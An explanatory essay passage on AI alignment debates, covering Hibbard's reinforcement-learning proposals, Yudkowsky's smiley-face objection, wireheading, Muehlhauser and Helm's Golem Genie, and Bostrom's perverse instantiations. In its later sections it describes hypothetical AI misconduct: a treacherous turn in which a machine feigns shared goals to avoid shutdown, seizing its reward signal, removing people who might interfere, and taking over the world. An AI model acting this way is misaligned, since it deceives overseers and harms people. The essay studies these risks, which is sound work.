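Hibbard was still confident in the spring of 2012, when Muehlhauser interviewed him by email. In the interview, published as Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard put their disagreement down to different intuitions and said that if he had a proven solution to the technical problem, he would publish it. He worried more that the rich and powerful would own the machines.

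But in September, after reading newer work on how reinforcement learners go wrong, Hibbard (2012) published a correction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He admitted that the machine he had proposed would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He said his 2004 and 2008 papers contained the same error. He credited the general point to the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and to Daniel Dewey, who had recently argued that reinforcement learners will change their surroundings to collect reward without doing what their designers intended.

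Hibbard did not mention Powell, though Powell's satisfaction centres are an example of the error, as is Yudkowsky's machine that rewrites its programmers' brains. He did not concede the point about the smiley faces. He wrote that he had already explained why that claim was wrong, and that the argument about it was "moot" now that he had admitted the true error.

He is entitled to say so on the narrow question. Whether the 2001 machine would make smileys no longer needs to be decided once its designer agrees that it would do something else we would hate. But the admission seriously weakens his charge of contradiction. The machine in the 2012 note accurately identifies who is human and measures how satisfied they are. It doesn't mistake pictures for faces or make any other mistake that a child would notice. It can be as intelligent as anyone likes and still go wrong, because altering people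 is an easier way to get reward than pleasing them as they are. Hibbard's own note therefore describes what he had challenged Yudkowsky to show in 2006, that reinforcement learning could succeed at intelligence and still fail at friendliness.

### The plan that replaced it

The note refers readers to a solution in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), a conference paper from the same year. Hibbard again split the machine in two, but differently. One agent first learns about the world without acting in it, and only then does another agent act.

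The learning agent studies a long record of people, their surroundings and their conversations. It looks for the computer program q that best explains the record, which Hibbard defines as the one with the highest value of

P(record | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits).

P(record | q) is the probability that program q would have produced that record. The other factor favours short programs. To be chosen over a program ten bits shorter, a program must make the record more than a million times as probable, because 4^10 is 1,048,576. Hibbard states this inductive bias explicitly here, whereas in 2006 he had left it to methods that had not yet been invented. The chosen program serves as a model of the world and includes a model of every person.

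The acting agent uses this model to score possible futures by having a model of each person rate them between 0 and 1. In Hibbard's first version of the formula, the ratings come from people as they would be in that future, but he immediately points out that this would give the agent a motive to alter them. He therefore uses ratings from people as they were when the agent started. Each modelled person explores a simulation of the future before rating it.

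Suppose a woman now likes company and her job, and a machine could either improve her life or alter her so that she was ecstatic in an empty room. She would rate the improved life 0.7 both now and later. Her altered self would rate the empty room 1.0, but her present self, shown the room and what had become of her, would rate it 0.05. The machine would alter her if it chose by her later ratings and improve her life if it chose by her present ones.

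The full score averages over everyone:

score = (1/n) × Σ f(rating by person i as they were at the start).

The function f rises more steeply for low ratings than for high ones, so the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. If f(x) were 3x − x², for example, lifting someone from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.25 to the sum, while lifting someone from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only 0.13. The n people come from a list that the designers draw up at the start, so the agent cannot raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please, which the six conditions had allowed.

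The list also helps against the molecular speakers, whose answers don't count because they aren't on it. The 2012 agent scores what it believes is happening in the world, rather than earning reward for hearing the word "yes". It must still do some classification, because it has to find the listed people in a model it learned for itself, and it could get that wrong.

Hibbard had thus accepted much of his opponents' criticism and had an answer to it that he lacked in 2006. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's own organization, gave the paper a prize for the best work on safety at that year's conference. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, recalled the prize with some pride and said the paper had since been largely forgotten. He felt vindicated by *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell also proposes that machines learn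 human preferences by watching people.

The design still has serious gaps. Nobody could run it, because finding the best program may require searching every program up to a certain length, and Hibbard himself calls the agent computable in principle but not in practice. More awkwardly, the learning agent needs others to talk to people on its behalf while it watches. The paper gives this job to many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents", and building those would already require solving a good part of the problem.

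It is also unclear what should happen as people's values change. Hibbard did not want to hold people forever to the values they started with, so his agent relearns them from time to time, perhaps at every step. It would then do only what people approved of at the time, but they might approve a series of small changes that led to an outcome nobody would have chosen at the beginning. In 2019 Hibbard called it an interesting question how people today would rate futures in which their values had changed.

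### Was either of them unfair?

Yudkowsky had a right to quote the 2001 column, since Hibbard had published it under his own name. But calling it a comment in a "peer-reviewed AI journal" overstated its standing, since it was a column in a graphics magazine and Hibbard later said that it described his solution only informally. Yudkowsky kept the old quotation because he could find no paragraph in the 2004 paper that would introduce the idea as clearly to a new reader.

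Hibbard's position was unclear at first. On 7 June he repudiated the fixed recognizer but added that he was not sure it would fail. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that Hibbard didn't sound alarmed. By 15 June Hibbard was clearer, and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column.

Yudkowsky had suggested a standard for such cases when discussing his own early guidelines for friendly AI, which he had abandoned. He told Hibbard that people could quote them as an example of what not to do if they made clear that he no longer held those views. He promised Hibbard a footnote, which appears in the draft of 31 August 2006. It links to Hibbard's criticism and Yudkowsky's response, says that the 2004 proposal supersedes the 2001 one, and describes the two layers accurately.

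The footnote barely meets the standard. It reports Hibbard's complaint as one about the tank story and reinforcement learning, but omits his main objection, that the example gave him a recognizer worse than any human when he had asked for a better one. The main text presents the 2001 plan as though he still held it, and one more sentence there would have corrected this. Yudkowsky did address the newer plan, though. He made a good objection to it in his letter with the molecular speakers example and again in *Magical Categories*.

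Hibbard was less fair to Yudkowsky on the main point. In his letter of 12 June, Yudkowsky wrote outright that a superintelligence could discriminate between smileys and human smiles, and that the dispute was over how it would classify them. In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard agreed to the new wording and gave his answer about consensus, but he ended the letter by complaining again about a machine unable to distinguish a smiley from a human. He made that complaint the centre of his public reply, where he listed it as one of Yudkowsky's assumptions and accused him of preferring drama to reason. The argument about consensus, which is much harder to answer, is not in the public reply itself but in the last of the letters, which the reply links to.

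## The dopamine drip and the people in jars: pleasure as the goal

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued largely about whether a machine would correctly recognize a smile. In the examples of the dopamine drip and the jars, the goal is pleasure or happiness itself, so that question does not arise. If something has gone wrong in these examples, the mistake was to choose one good thing and have the machine maximize it.

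### Half a sentence in the *New Yorker*

Marcus wanted to persuade general readers that machines will need ethics. He expected automated cars to become so much safer than human drivers that within two or three decades the law might forbid people to drive. He thought that from then on ethical systems for machines would "no longer be optional". A LessWrong post, *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, noted that his essay also covered robot soldiers and touched on superintelligence only indirectly.

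Marcus used the dopamine drip to explain why a simple moral rule isn't enough. He goes on in the same sentence to describe an automated car that aims to minimize harm and therefore never leaves the driveway. Loosemore left out the car when he quoted the passage, though it makes Marcus's point clearer. The car perfectly meets the one standard its designers gave it, but it is useless because they also wanted it to take them places. It doesn't need to be superintelligent, or even clever, to fail in this way.

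Marcus then compared nearly all easy solutions to the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In Goethe's poem, which many people know from Disney's *Fantasia*, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he has forgotten the word that stops it. The broom fetches water as ordered, and the house floods because of what the apprentice left out of the order. Marcus's comparison also includes a genie, which comes from other stories with a similar moral. The poem ends well because the master comes home and knows the word, but nobody could stop an all-powerful computer that way.

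The drip is a minor part of the essay. Marcus introduced it with "for example", hedged it with "might", and did not discuss how the computer would work or whether it would know that people objected. He then immediately complained that the world spends very little money each year on machine morality.

Marcus linked his remark about easy solutions to a forthcoming chapter from the Singularity Institute. This was almost certainly *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), which also describes a genie and a machine that maximizes pleasure. If so, he was passing on the institute's argument to a wider public, and his example is not independent support for it.

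A literal dopamine drip would give little pleasure. Dopamine in the bloodstream hardly enters the brain, and doctors usually give it intravenously to raise a patient's blood pressure. Neuroscientists also connect dopamine more closely with wanting things than with enjoying them. This error does not hurt Marcus's argument, because a superintelligence would know this and pick a better drug. We can take "dopamine drip" to mean any treatment that gives lasting pleasure without unpleasant after-effects. Hibbard's 2004 defence against short-lived pleasures would not stop such a treatment, because it relied on the misery that follows these pleasures.

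The LessWrong post called the drip an example of wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain or the reward signal, without the events that normally cause it. Marcus's computer does this to us. A machine whose only goal was its own reward might do it to itself instead, and would then have no reason to give us pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore considered only machines whose goals concern the state of the world.

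### People who are happiest in jars

In MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, Muehlhauser used the jars to explain how an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent machines, might be dangerous. He suggested that for a machine with the goal of maximizing human happiness, rewiring us might be easier than maintaining a world that satisfies our complicated wants. He wanted to show that a kind-sounding goal can have consequences its designers never thought of.

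He later explained the brain surgery. According to some neuroscientists, pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain, called hedonic hotspots, add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. At present these regions add it to a large and subtle range of experiences. The machine would rewire them to add it whenever a person sat in a jar. The drip drugs a brain that still has its old tastes, whereas the surgery changes people's tastes, so those in the jars might sincerely prefer being there to anything else.

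Muehlhauser also considered a machine whose goal was to satisfy people's desires, or to make them report that they are happy. It could rewire us too, or it could kill all humans and animals and replace them with beings it had designed to be satisfied in jars.

In 2011, a commenter on *Singularity FAQ*, the LessWrong post that announced the list, asked how Muehlhauser knew which plan was easier. A simple rule can generate an intricate fractal, so a rich and varied world might not be hard to produce. But Muehlhauser's example does not depend on the jars being easier. Suppose the machine measures happiness from 0 to 100. In the best world it can build for people as they are now, they still quarrel and grieve, and they average 85. In the jars they average 100, so the machine will choose the jars. Ease decides the choice only if both plans could reach 100, and then mostly because the easier plan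 is more likely to work.

Muehlhauser claimed more about his machine's motives than Marcus did. Marcus wrote only that somebody had programmed the computer to maximize pleasure. Muehlhauser's jars passage, as Loosemore quoted it in 2014, describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". A benevolent person would care a great deal if everybody begged not to go into a jar, so the example appears to contradict itself. Loosemore's objection starts from this apparent contradiction.

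The page now has "superficially benevolent motivations" instead, and gives November 2015 as the date of its last change. The new wording suits the example better. The designers wanted benevolence but built a machine that maximizes happiness, and the two look much the same until the machine is powerful enough to rewire people. The old wording could mean this too, if "successfully" meant only that the machine had the goal its designers had written, but Loosemore reasonably read it literally.

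### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm turned the problem into a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie appears and says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anybody tells it. Either way, it will enforce the theory forever, and you cannot change your mind.

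They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. Their example is a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper, for which they cite a 1996 novel by Terry Pratchett.

The genie has two properties that make it dangerous. "Superpower" means that it can reshape reality in unprecedented ways, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that people do not expect. "Literalness" means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and acts in ways that offend common sense. The example depends on both properties, because a literal-minded servant with little power would do only minor harm, such as ruining a dish, and a very powerful servant with common sense would stop once the dish was clean.

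The definition of literalness that Loosemore quoted is ambiguous, because "recognizes only" could mean that the genie can't understand a vaguely worded request. Muehlhauser had defined literalness differently in the MIRI list, where a superintelligence acts on "the mechanisms it is designed with, not the hopes its designers had in mind". A machine could fit that description and still know exactly what its designers hoped for. Yudkowsky told Hibbard the same thing, and this version is much easier to defend, because a machine that couldn't follow a vague request would not be very intelligent.

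Muehlhauser and Helm attributed the same two properties to a machine they called a "superoptimizer". They avoided "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with honesty and modesty, and they meant only that the machine is very good at achieving its goals.

### Putting moral theories to the test

Moral philosophers often test a theory by looking for a case in which it recommends something dreadful. So far they have found one for every theory, a pattern Muehlhauser and Helm compared to a merry-go-round. The genie makes these tests harsher because, as a superoptimizer, it would act on the theory even in those cases. A person who believes that only pleasure matters will probably still keep promises and look after their children.

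They showed that the outcome also depends on how somebody writes the theory down:

| Goal given to the machine | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Maximize the pleasure that human brains add to sensations | Add as much as possible to every sensation, or just to an easy one such as lying still |
| Maximize reward signals in any mind, human or digital | Make trillions of tiny minds with their signals turned up to the highest number |
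| Minimize human suffering | Kill everybody painlessly |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Rewire people so that lying on the ground satisfies them completely |

The best-known outcome comes from hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much pleasure as possible. The genie uses all available resources to make copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, and each copy repeats the most pleasant experience possible in an endless loop. (Bostrom describes something very similar in *Superintelligence*, but for a machine with the goal of making us happy, not the one that makes us smile.)

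The minds are tiny because a small mind leaves room for more of them. If R is the amount of resources, c the cost of one mind and p the pleasure in each mind, then

total pleasure = (R / c) × p.

Suppose that R is 1,000, and that a human life uses 10 and contains 8 units of pleasure. R can then support 100 people, who have 800 units in total. If a tiny mind uses 0.01 and contains 10 units, R can support 100,000 of them, with a total of a million. Even if each contained only a tenth as much pleasure as a person, their total would be 80,000, a hundred times the human one. The machine repeats one experience because variety adds nothing to the total in this formula and would presumably need a larger mind.

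The sum depends on counting each copy separately. If a thousand identical copies of one experience were worth no more than one, the machine would have to vary the minds it made, though it still wouldn't need people. A machine that maximized average pleasure wouldn't need many copies either, but Hibbard's 2001 warning about averages would apply to it.

The second row of the table brings back a difficulty that the drip seemed to avoid. A reward signal is only a number in a circuit. If pleasure means any such signal, the machine can make trillions of circuits with very high numbers, and perhaps none of them feels anything. This would be the same kind of mistake as with the smiley faces, because the designers' definition of pleasure includes things that are not pleasure. The drip avoids this only because Marcus let us assume the computer knows what pleasure is.

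### Why desires are no easier

Muehlhauser and Helm gave two reasons why a superoptimizer told to give people what they want, rather than to make them feel good, might still rewire us. The first is that a person's desires are partly inconsistent. Somebody may choose differently between the same two options depending on how they are described, and no world can satisfy both preferences. The second is that different people's desires conflict, as when two people both want to win the same election. Rewiring solves both problems, because a person who wants only to lie on the ground has no conflicting desires and isn't competing with anybody. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers against an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values".

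Muehlhauser wrote in the *Singularity FAQ* post that if designers forbade a machine to thwart human desires, the machine could rewire those desires. A reader made the good objection that people want to keep their desires, so rewiring them would thwart one. Somebody replied that people would be powerless to stop a superintelligence, but this missed the point, because nobody would have to stop a machine that obeyed the rule.

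Another commenter answered by asking whether the machine would go by people's original desires or their later ones, a choice that Hibbard also faced in his 2012 design. If it goes by the later desires, it can make them easy to satisfy, but if it goes by the original ones, nobody can ever usefully change their mind.

The reader pointed out that people also want to be able to change their minds. The commenter agreed but thought this would bring back the first problem, because the machine could steer people towards desires that were easy to satisfy. It might do this through very persuasive conversation, or by arranging which philosophers they met. The change of mind would look normal, and no simple rule against tampering with brains would prevent it.

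The commenter also considered a machine that updates its goal as people's desires change. At any given time, it judges every plan by people's current desires. If it keeps the updating mechanism, a later version will shape the world to suit later desires, which is worse by the current standard, so it has a reason to remove the mechanism. Hibbard's 2012 agent, which periodically relearns people's values, might have the same reason unless its designers put the relearning beyond its control.

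Muehlhauser and Helm recommended basing a machine's goals on the desires people would have if they knew more and had thought longer about what they wanted to want. One of their examples is a woman who desires cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that followed her considered wishes would not keep feeding her cake. It would also have less reason to put her in a jar, since hardly anyone would ask for that after thinking about it. They admitted that nobody knew how to work out such desires, whose to use, or how far different people's would agree.

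### What if pleasure is all that matters?

Hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Some philosophers still defend this view, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite. A consistent hedonist could say that a machine that filled the universe with blissful little minds had done the right thing. The hedonist might add that this outcome seems bleak to us because we are imagining it from the outside, and that the minds themselves are not bored.

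Muehlhauser and Helm treat our dislike of such worlds as a sign that we value more than pleasure. But later in the chapter they argue that people understand their own values badly. They cite studies in which the presence of freshly baked bread, or a bad smell too faint to notice, affected moral judgements. In another study, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the men did not notice, and they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. If our judgements are that unreliable, a hedonist may reasonably ask why our dislike of the tiny minds should count for much.

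The best answer is that people's dislike of these outcomes is evidence about what they value, even if it is poor evidence about what is good. That is enough for a programmer who wants to build a machine people will be glad to have, but it does not refute hedonism.

The objection also affects whether we should call these cases perverse instantiations. In the terms used earlier, a perverse instantiation scores high on U, the rule the machine follows, and low on V, the rule for what its designers wanted. If the designers wanted only pleasure and wrote that down correctly, U and V are the same rule and the drip is a success, though it might surprise them. The rest of us would still have a serious complaint about who got to choose the machine's values, which was Hibbard's worry in 2003.

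The outcome is therefore perverse only in relation to other things people care about, such as truth, friendship, freedom and doing something with their lives. Most designers care about these things. If they tell a machine to maximize pleasure, it is probably because pleasure usually comes with the other things and is easier to describe, but the drip provides pleasure without them.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. They might believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life, and thought we should not, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. His example is a better test of hedonism than the drip, which somebody might hate only because the computer imposes it on them or because it sounds monotonous. People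 choose whether to enter Nozick's machine, and the life inside it can be as varied as they please.

The jars raise a further difficulty, which Robin Lee Powell had already put to Hibbard in 2006 with his satisfaction centres. Someone considering Nozick's machine can refuse it because of their present values, but someone in a jar no longer has those values and might turn down an offer to be let out.

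In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce hopes that people will edit their own genes to get rid of suffering and enjoy "gradients of lifelong bliss", in which some experiences would still feel better than others. His proposal makes it harder to say that rewiring the brain for pleasure is wrong in itself. The jars seem much worse than this partly because the machine decides for us and leaves us with so little to do.

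However, even a strict hedonist should fear the smiley-face machine. Unlike a person on the drip, a molecular picture of a smile feels no pleasure, so a galaxy covered in such pictures would contain none.

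## Bostrom's make-us-smile case and the failure of successive patches

In the earlier examples, the designers get only one attempt at writing the goal. In *Is the default outcome doom?*, the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom has them notice the flaw in their goal and add a condition to rule it out, but the machine finds another way to do much the same thing.

### From frozen faces to the bliss loop

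The first goal is "Make us smile", and the machine paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. Bostrom explains that the machine chooses this method because it achieves the goal more fully than the methods we would normally use. Paralysis keeps everybody smiling all the time, whereas a joke makes some people smile for a few seconds. These are real human faces, unlike Yudkowsky's molecular pictures, so a better smile detector would not help.

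The designers try again with "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". This rules out only one way of producing smiles, so the machine now produces them by stimulating the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

Bostrom then gives up on outward signs such as smiles and tries "Make us happy", a goal that is much harder to write down. In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, he points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Programmers would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and locations in the computer's memory, and a philosopher's paraphrase in other abstract words would not help. He sets this problem aside and supposes that they succeed, in which case the machine puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

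If the goal is as much pleasure as possible, Bostrom thinks even electrodes are inefficient. The machine could instead upload people, which means copying their minds into a computer and running them there, and give them the digital equivalent of a drug. It could then record one minute of ecstasy and repeat it forever on fast computers, which Bostrom calls a "bliss loop". This satisfies the goal only if the digital minds count as "us"; otherwise the machine would have to use electrodes or find another method.

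### Scoring five actions

The following invented scores rate five actions from 0 to 100 on how much people smile, how happy they are, and how well the result matches what the designers wanted. To keep the example simple, every action is certain to work.

| Action | Smiles | Happiness | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve people's lives | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Paralyse their faces | 100 | 5 | 0 |
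| Stimulate the motor cortex | 98 | 5 | 0 |
| Put electrodes in their pleasure centres | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Upload them and run the bliss loop | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The bliss loop scores 0 for smiles because the uploaded minds have no faces. Of the options the conditions allow, the machine picks the one with the highest score in the column for its goal, and the last column has no effect on its choice. The next table adds three conditions that Bostrom does not discuss, one against using the motor cortex and two for the happiness goal.

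| Goal as written | Action that comes first | Score on the goal | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyse faces | 100 | 0 |
| … without interfering with facial muscles | Stimulate the motor cortex | 98 | 0 |
| … or with the motor cortex | Electrodes | 90 | 5 |
| Make us happy | Bliss loop | 100 | 0 |
| … without uploading anybody | Electrodes | 95 | 5 |
| … or interfering with anybody's brain | Improve people's lives | 70 | 90 |

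Each condition removes an action from the list but leaves the other scores alone. If B is the set of actions that the conditions forbid, then

chosen action = the action a outside B with the highest expected U(a).

The patched goal still leaves out V, the rule for what the designers wanted. A patch helps only if the remaining action that ranks highest under U also happens to be good under V.

In the last row it is, but the table lists only the five actions somebody thought of, so the designers could be wrong to think they have finished. Suppose there is a sixth, in which robots pose as each person's friends and colleagues and admire everything they do. This involves no uploading or surgery, and none of the conditions forbids it. If it scores 85 for happiness and 10 for what the designers wanted, it beats improving people's lives.

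A real machine would have far more than six options. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* (2021), Christof Wolf-Brenner imagines a program that controls a mouse in a maze and can chain together up to ten steps, each one of three actions. That allows 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 different chains. The programmers know all three actions but will never look at most of the chains.

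Bostrom's sequence therefore shows that ruling out known failures gives no assurance about unknown ones, but it does not show that every goal has a disastrous best outcome. He chose goals that fail, and he claims only that "many final goals" that look safe are unsafe. If the sixth action had scored 65 for happiness, the patched goal would have worked.

### Surprising plans and perverse ones

Wolf-Brenner's main complaint is that the term "perverse instantiation" is vague, because Bostrom defines it by what the programmers intended. "Make us smile" does not specify what counts as a smile, who "us" includes, or whether to maximize the number of smiles or their length. Wolf-Brenner compares the machine to someone who makes a ham sandwich for a guest without knowing the guest is vegetarian, and he doesn't think we should blame the sandwich-maker.

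He sees another difficulty even when the goal is clear. We use AI partly because it finds solutions we would not have thought of. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it surprised observers with move 37 of the second game, which it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. Its programmers cannot have intended a move they had never thought of, which raises the question of whether we should call it perverse.

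We should not count move 37 as a perverse instantiation, because the programmers wanted to win at Go by the rules, and the move helped them do it. A plan can be unexpected and still score well on both U and V. Wolf-Brenner suspects that the definition confuses "unintended" with "unanticipated". We can separate the two by asking whether the designers would have objected if someone had shown them the plan beforehand. They would have objected to the frozen faces but not to move 37. The vegetarian would have objected to the ham sandwich, so it is a small perverse instantiation, even though the person who made it did nothing wrong.

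Wolf-Brenner also mentions an experiment in which programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The seekers learned to exploit the way the simulation handled movement, riding on crates to get over the hiders' shelters. It is unclear whether this was perverse, because that depends on whether the researchers wanted good hide-and-seek or just wanted to see what would win.

The word "perverse" can also mislead people into imagining a machine that twists our words on purpose, like a genie in a story. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post in the LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that such genies want to teach a lesson about rash wishes. Bostrom's machine isn't designed to teach a lesson, and it causes harm as a side effect of carrying out its goal.

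### "This is not what we meant"

Bostrom expects readers to protest that a superintelligence must surely know that nobody who asked for happiness meant a drugged recording. He replies that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. What we meant matters to the machine only as a means. (Bensinger had given Loosemore a fuller version of this answer in 2013.)

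A machine that knows what its programmers hoped for can pretend to share those hopes so that they don't shut it down or change its goal. It can stop pretending once it has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way whatever anyone else does.

Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the machine can please the sponsor only in ordinary ways, so it answers questions helpfully, has a delightful personality and makes money. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. If it is not yet strong enough to use them, it may hide the idea. Bostrom calls the sudden change from good behaviour to bad a "treacherous turn". In 2003, Yudkowsky had predicted much the same of his mannequin-making machine.

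This answer deals with the charge that the machine is stupid, since knowing exactly what people mean makes it better at deceiving them. But if the machine can understand what we mean, why don't the designers make that its goal? Part of the difficulty is that they have to put a goal into the seed AI, the weaker first program that is supposed to improve itself into a superintelligence. That program may not yet understand what people mean by happiness, and by the time it does, it already has a goal and a reason to protect it.

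Bostrom thinks the idea of having the machine do what we meant deserves more work, and he returns to it in chapter 13. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* describes his suggestion as telling the machine to pursue the values we would have asked for if we were as smart as it is. When in doubt, it should make an educated guess or shut itself down in a controlled way. He therefore leaves open that a superintelligence could care what we meant, but claims that understanding what we meant would not be enough to make it care.

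### Guilt and wireheading

Bostrom also considers giving the machine a conscience, with the goal "Act so as to avoid the pangs of bad conscience". The machine then removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

The other goal is to maximize the machine's total future reward signal, with later rewards counting for less. Programmers know how to write this one, because reinforcement learning already uses goals of this kind. The trainer rewards good behaviour, but once the machine is strong enough, it can seize the reward mechanism and hold the signal at its maximum, which Bostrom calls wireheading.

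That might sound harmless, as if the machine would lose interest in the world like a heroin addict. But even an addict has to secure a supply of the drug, and Bostrom argues that the machine would similarly protect its future reward. Suppose the reward is at most 1 at each step, and γ, the setting that makes later rewards count for less, is 0.99. If q is the chance at each step that somebody turns the signal off for good, the expected total is

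1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The total is about 50 when q is 1 per cent, 91 when q is 0.1 per cent, and 99 when q is 0.01 per cent. The machine can nearly double its total by cutting the chance of interference from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which it might do by building defences or getting rid of people who could interfere. Further precautions always raise the total, but by less and less.

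Bostrom calls this second kind of harm "infrastructure profusion", because the machine turns more and more of the universe into equipment that serves its goal. In his other example, a machine with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into a computer. The answer is what they asked for, so Bostrom treats this as a separate failure from perverse instantiation. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay on the IEET website, treats it as a special case of perverse instantiation. In terms of U and V, Danaher is right, because V scores the whole outcome, including what the machine did to get there.

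A limited goal may not help either. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might go on checking forever and build ever larger computers to help. The designers could let it stop searching once it finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. But the first such plan it finds might be the most extreme one, since that also meets the threshold.

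### How much does a failed search tell us?

Danaher argues that the failures occur because our biases and mental filters keep us from considering some plans. If someone asks us how to make people smile, we think of jokes, not paralysis. A machine without those filters may find that jokes are slow and laborious and that paralysis works better. The same filters also explain why patches arrive too late, since designers can forbid only the plans they think of.

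But Danaher is uneasy about the treacherous turn, which he says comes with "significant epistemic costs". If a well-behaved machine may be pretending, its good behaviour is little evidence that it is safe, and it is hard to say what would be. In a 2015 paper, he compared people who argue this way to sceptical theists, who hold that we cannot conclude from apparently pointless suffering that God has no reason for it.

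Bostrom's advice about patches is open to a similar complaint. If we find a perverse way of carrying out a goal, we should reject the goal. If we think as hard as we can and find none, he says we should still worry that a superintelligence will. So it may seem that neither result could count in the goal's favour.

In fact a failed search does count for something, and how much depends on how good we are at searching. Suppose there is an even chance that a goal has a disastrous flaw, and that the testers would find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the goal is flawed falls from 50 per cent to

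(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If people searching for a flaw would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability that one remains after they find nothing falls only to about 44 per cent. Bostrom argues that we should expect to be poor at finding flaws compared with a mind so much cleverer than ours. He also notes that nobody would be left to try again after a failure of this kind, so even a 17 per cent chance would be far too high.

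The complaint therefore doesn't refute his worry, but the worry depends on an estimate of how much a superintelligence would find that we had missed. Nobody knows how to make that estimate well. Danaher says that outlandish possibilities may or may not become probable once a machine is very advanced, and that it is hard to settle what standard to use.

### Leaving the world as it is

The leader of the reading group asked for a goal that would lead a machine to make a set number of paperclips and then do nothing. One reader proposed making ten paperclips and then stopping, without killing people, disturbing the world or "in any way preventing it from going on as usual". The reader argued that this goal has no perverse instantiation, because anything perverse would stop the world from going on as usual. The reader added that if the machine could not understand that condition, there would be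 no reason to think it could understand "make 10 paperclips" either.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* replied that making paperclips itself disturbs the world a little, because the machine needs a few grams of metal, so the condition must apply only after the paperclips exist. The machine could then take over the planet so that nobody could interrupt it, make exactly ten paperclips in a heavily defended factory, and shut down.

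This reply is too quick, because the condition covers the whole job and a takeover plainly breaks it. But the few grams of metal do raise a real problem. Any action changes something, so the designers have to specify how much change is acceptable, and what kind. If they allow too little, the machine can't pick up the wire, and if they allow too much, it can carry out plans they haven't considered. The reader was wrong to think that anyone who could specify a paperclip could specify the rest, because a paperclip is a bent piece of wire, whereas "as usual" covers nearly everything people care about.

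Bostrom says a machine would have no reason to stop after making its paperclips unless it had a special kind of motivation system, or its goal penalized plans with "excessively wide-ranging impacts on the world". The reader's condition is a penalty of that kind, and Bostrom doesn't argue that such penalties must fail. But they suit small jobs best, because people who ask a machine to make everyone happy want the world to change.

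In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) disputes that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine. He proposes picking a group of admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the machine cannot change their minds.

This is much better than the patches in Bostrom's sequence, because it judges the result instead of listing forbidden methods. It would rule out the frozen faces, the electrodes and the bliss loop, and probably the robot friends that nobody had thought of. Hibbard's 2012 design gets a similar benefit from asking people as they were at the start. In both cases, the programmers still have to make the machine's goal depend on those people's real judgements rather than on a proxy that a powerful machine could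 satisfy more easily.

### Pinker on conflicting goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this line of argument misunderstands intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means in context. The argument comes from his chapter on existential threats, which was also the source of Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores every other "artificially stupid" in another passage, which ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes.

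Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence could work out what we meant, so the claim about conflicting goals is more interesting. A person who wants to make guests smile also wants them to come back and would hate to hurt them, so paralysing their faces conflicts with those other goals. A machine whose only final goal is smiles has no such conflict. It may be superb at balancing speed against secrecy, but both are only means to more smiles.

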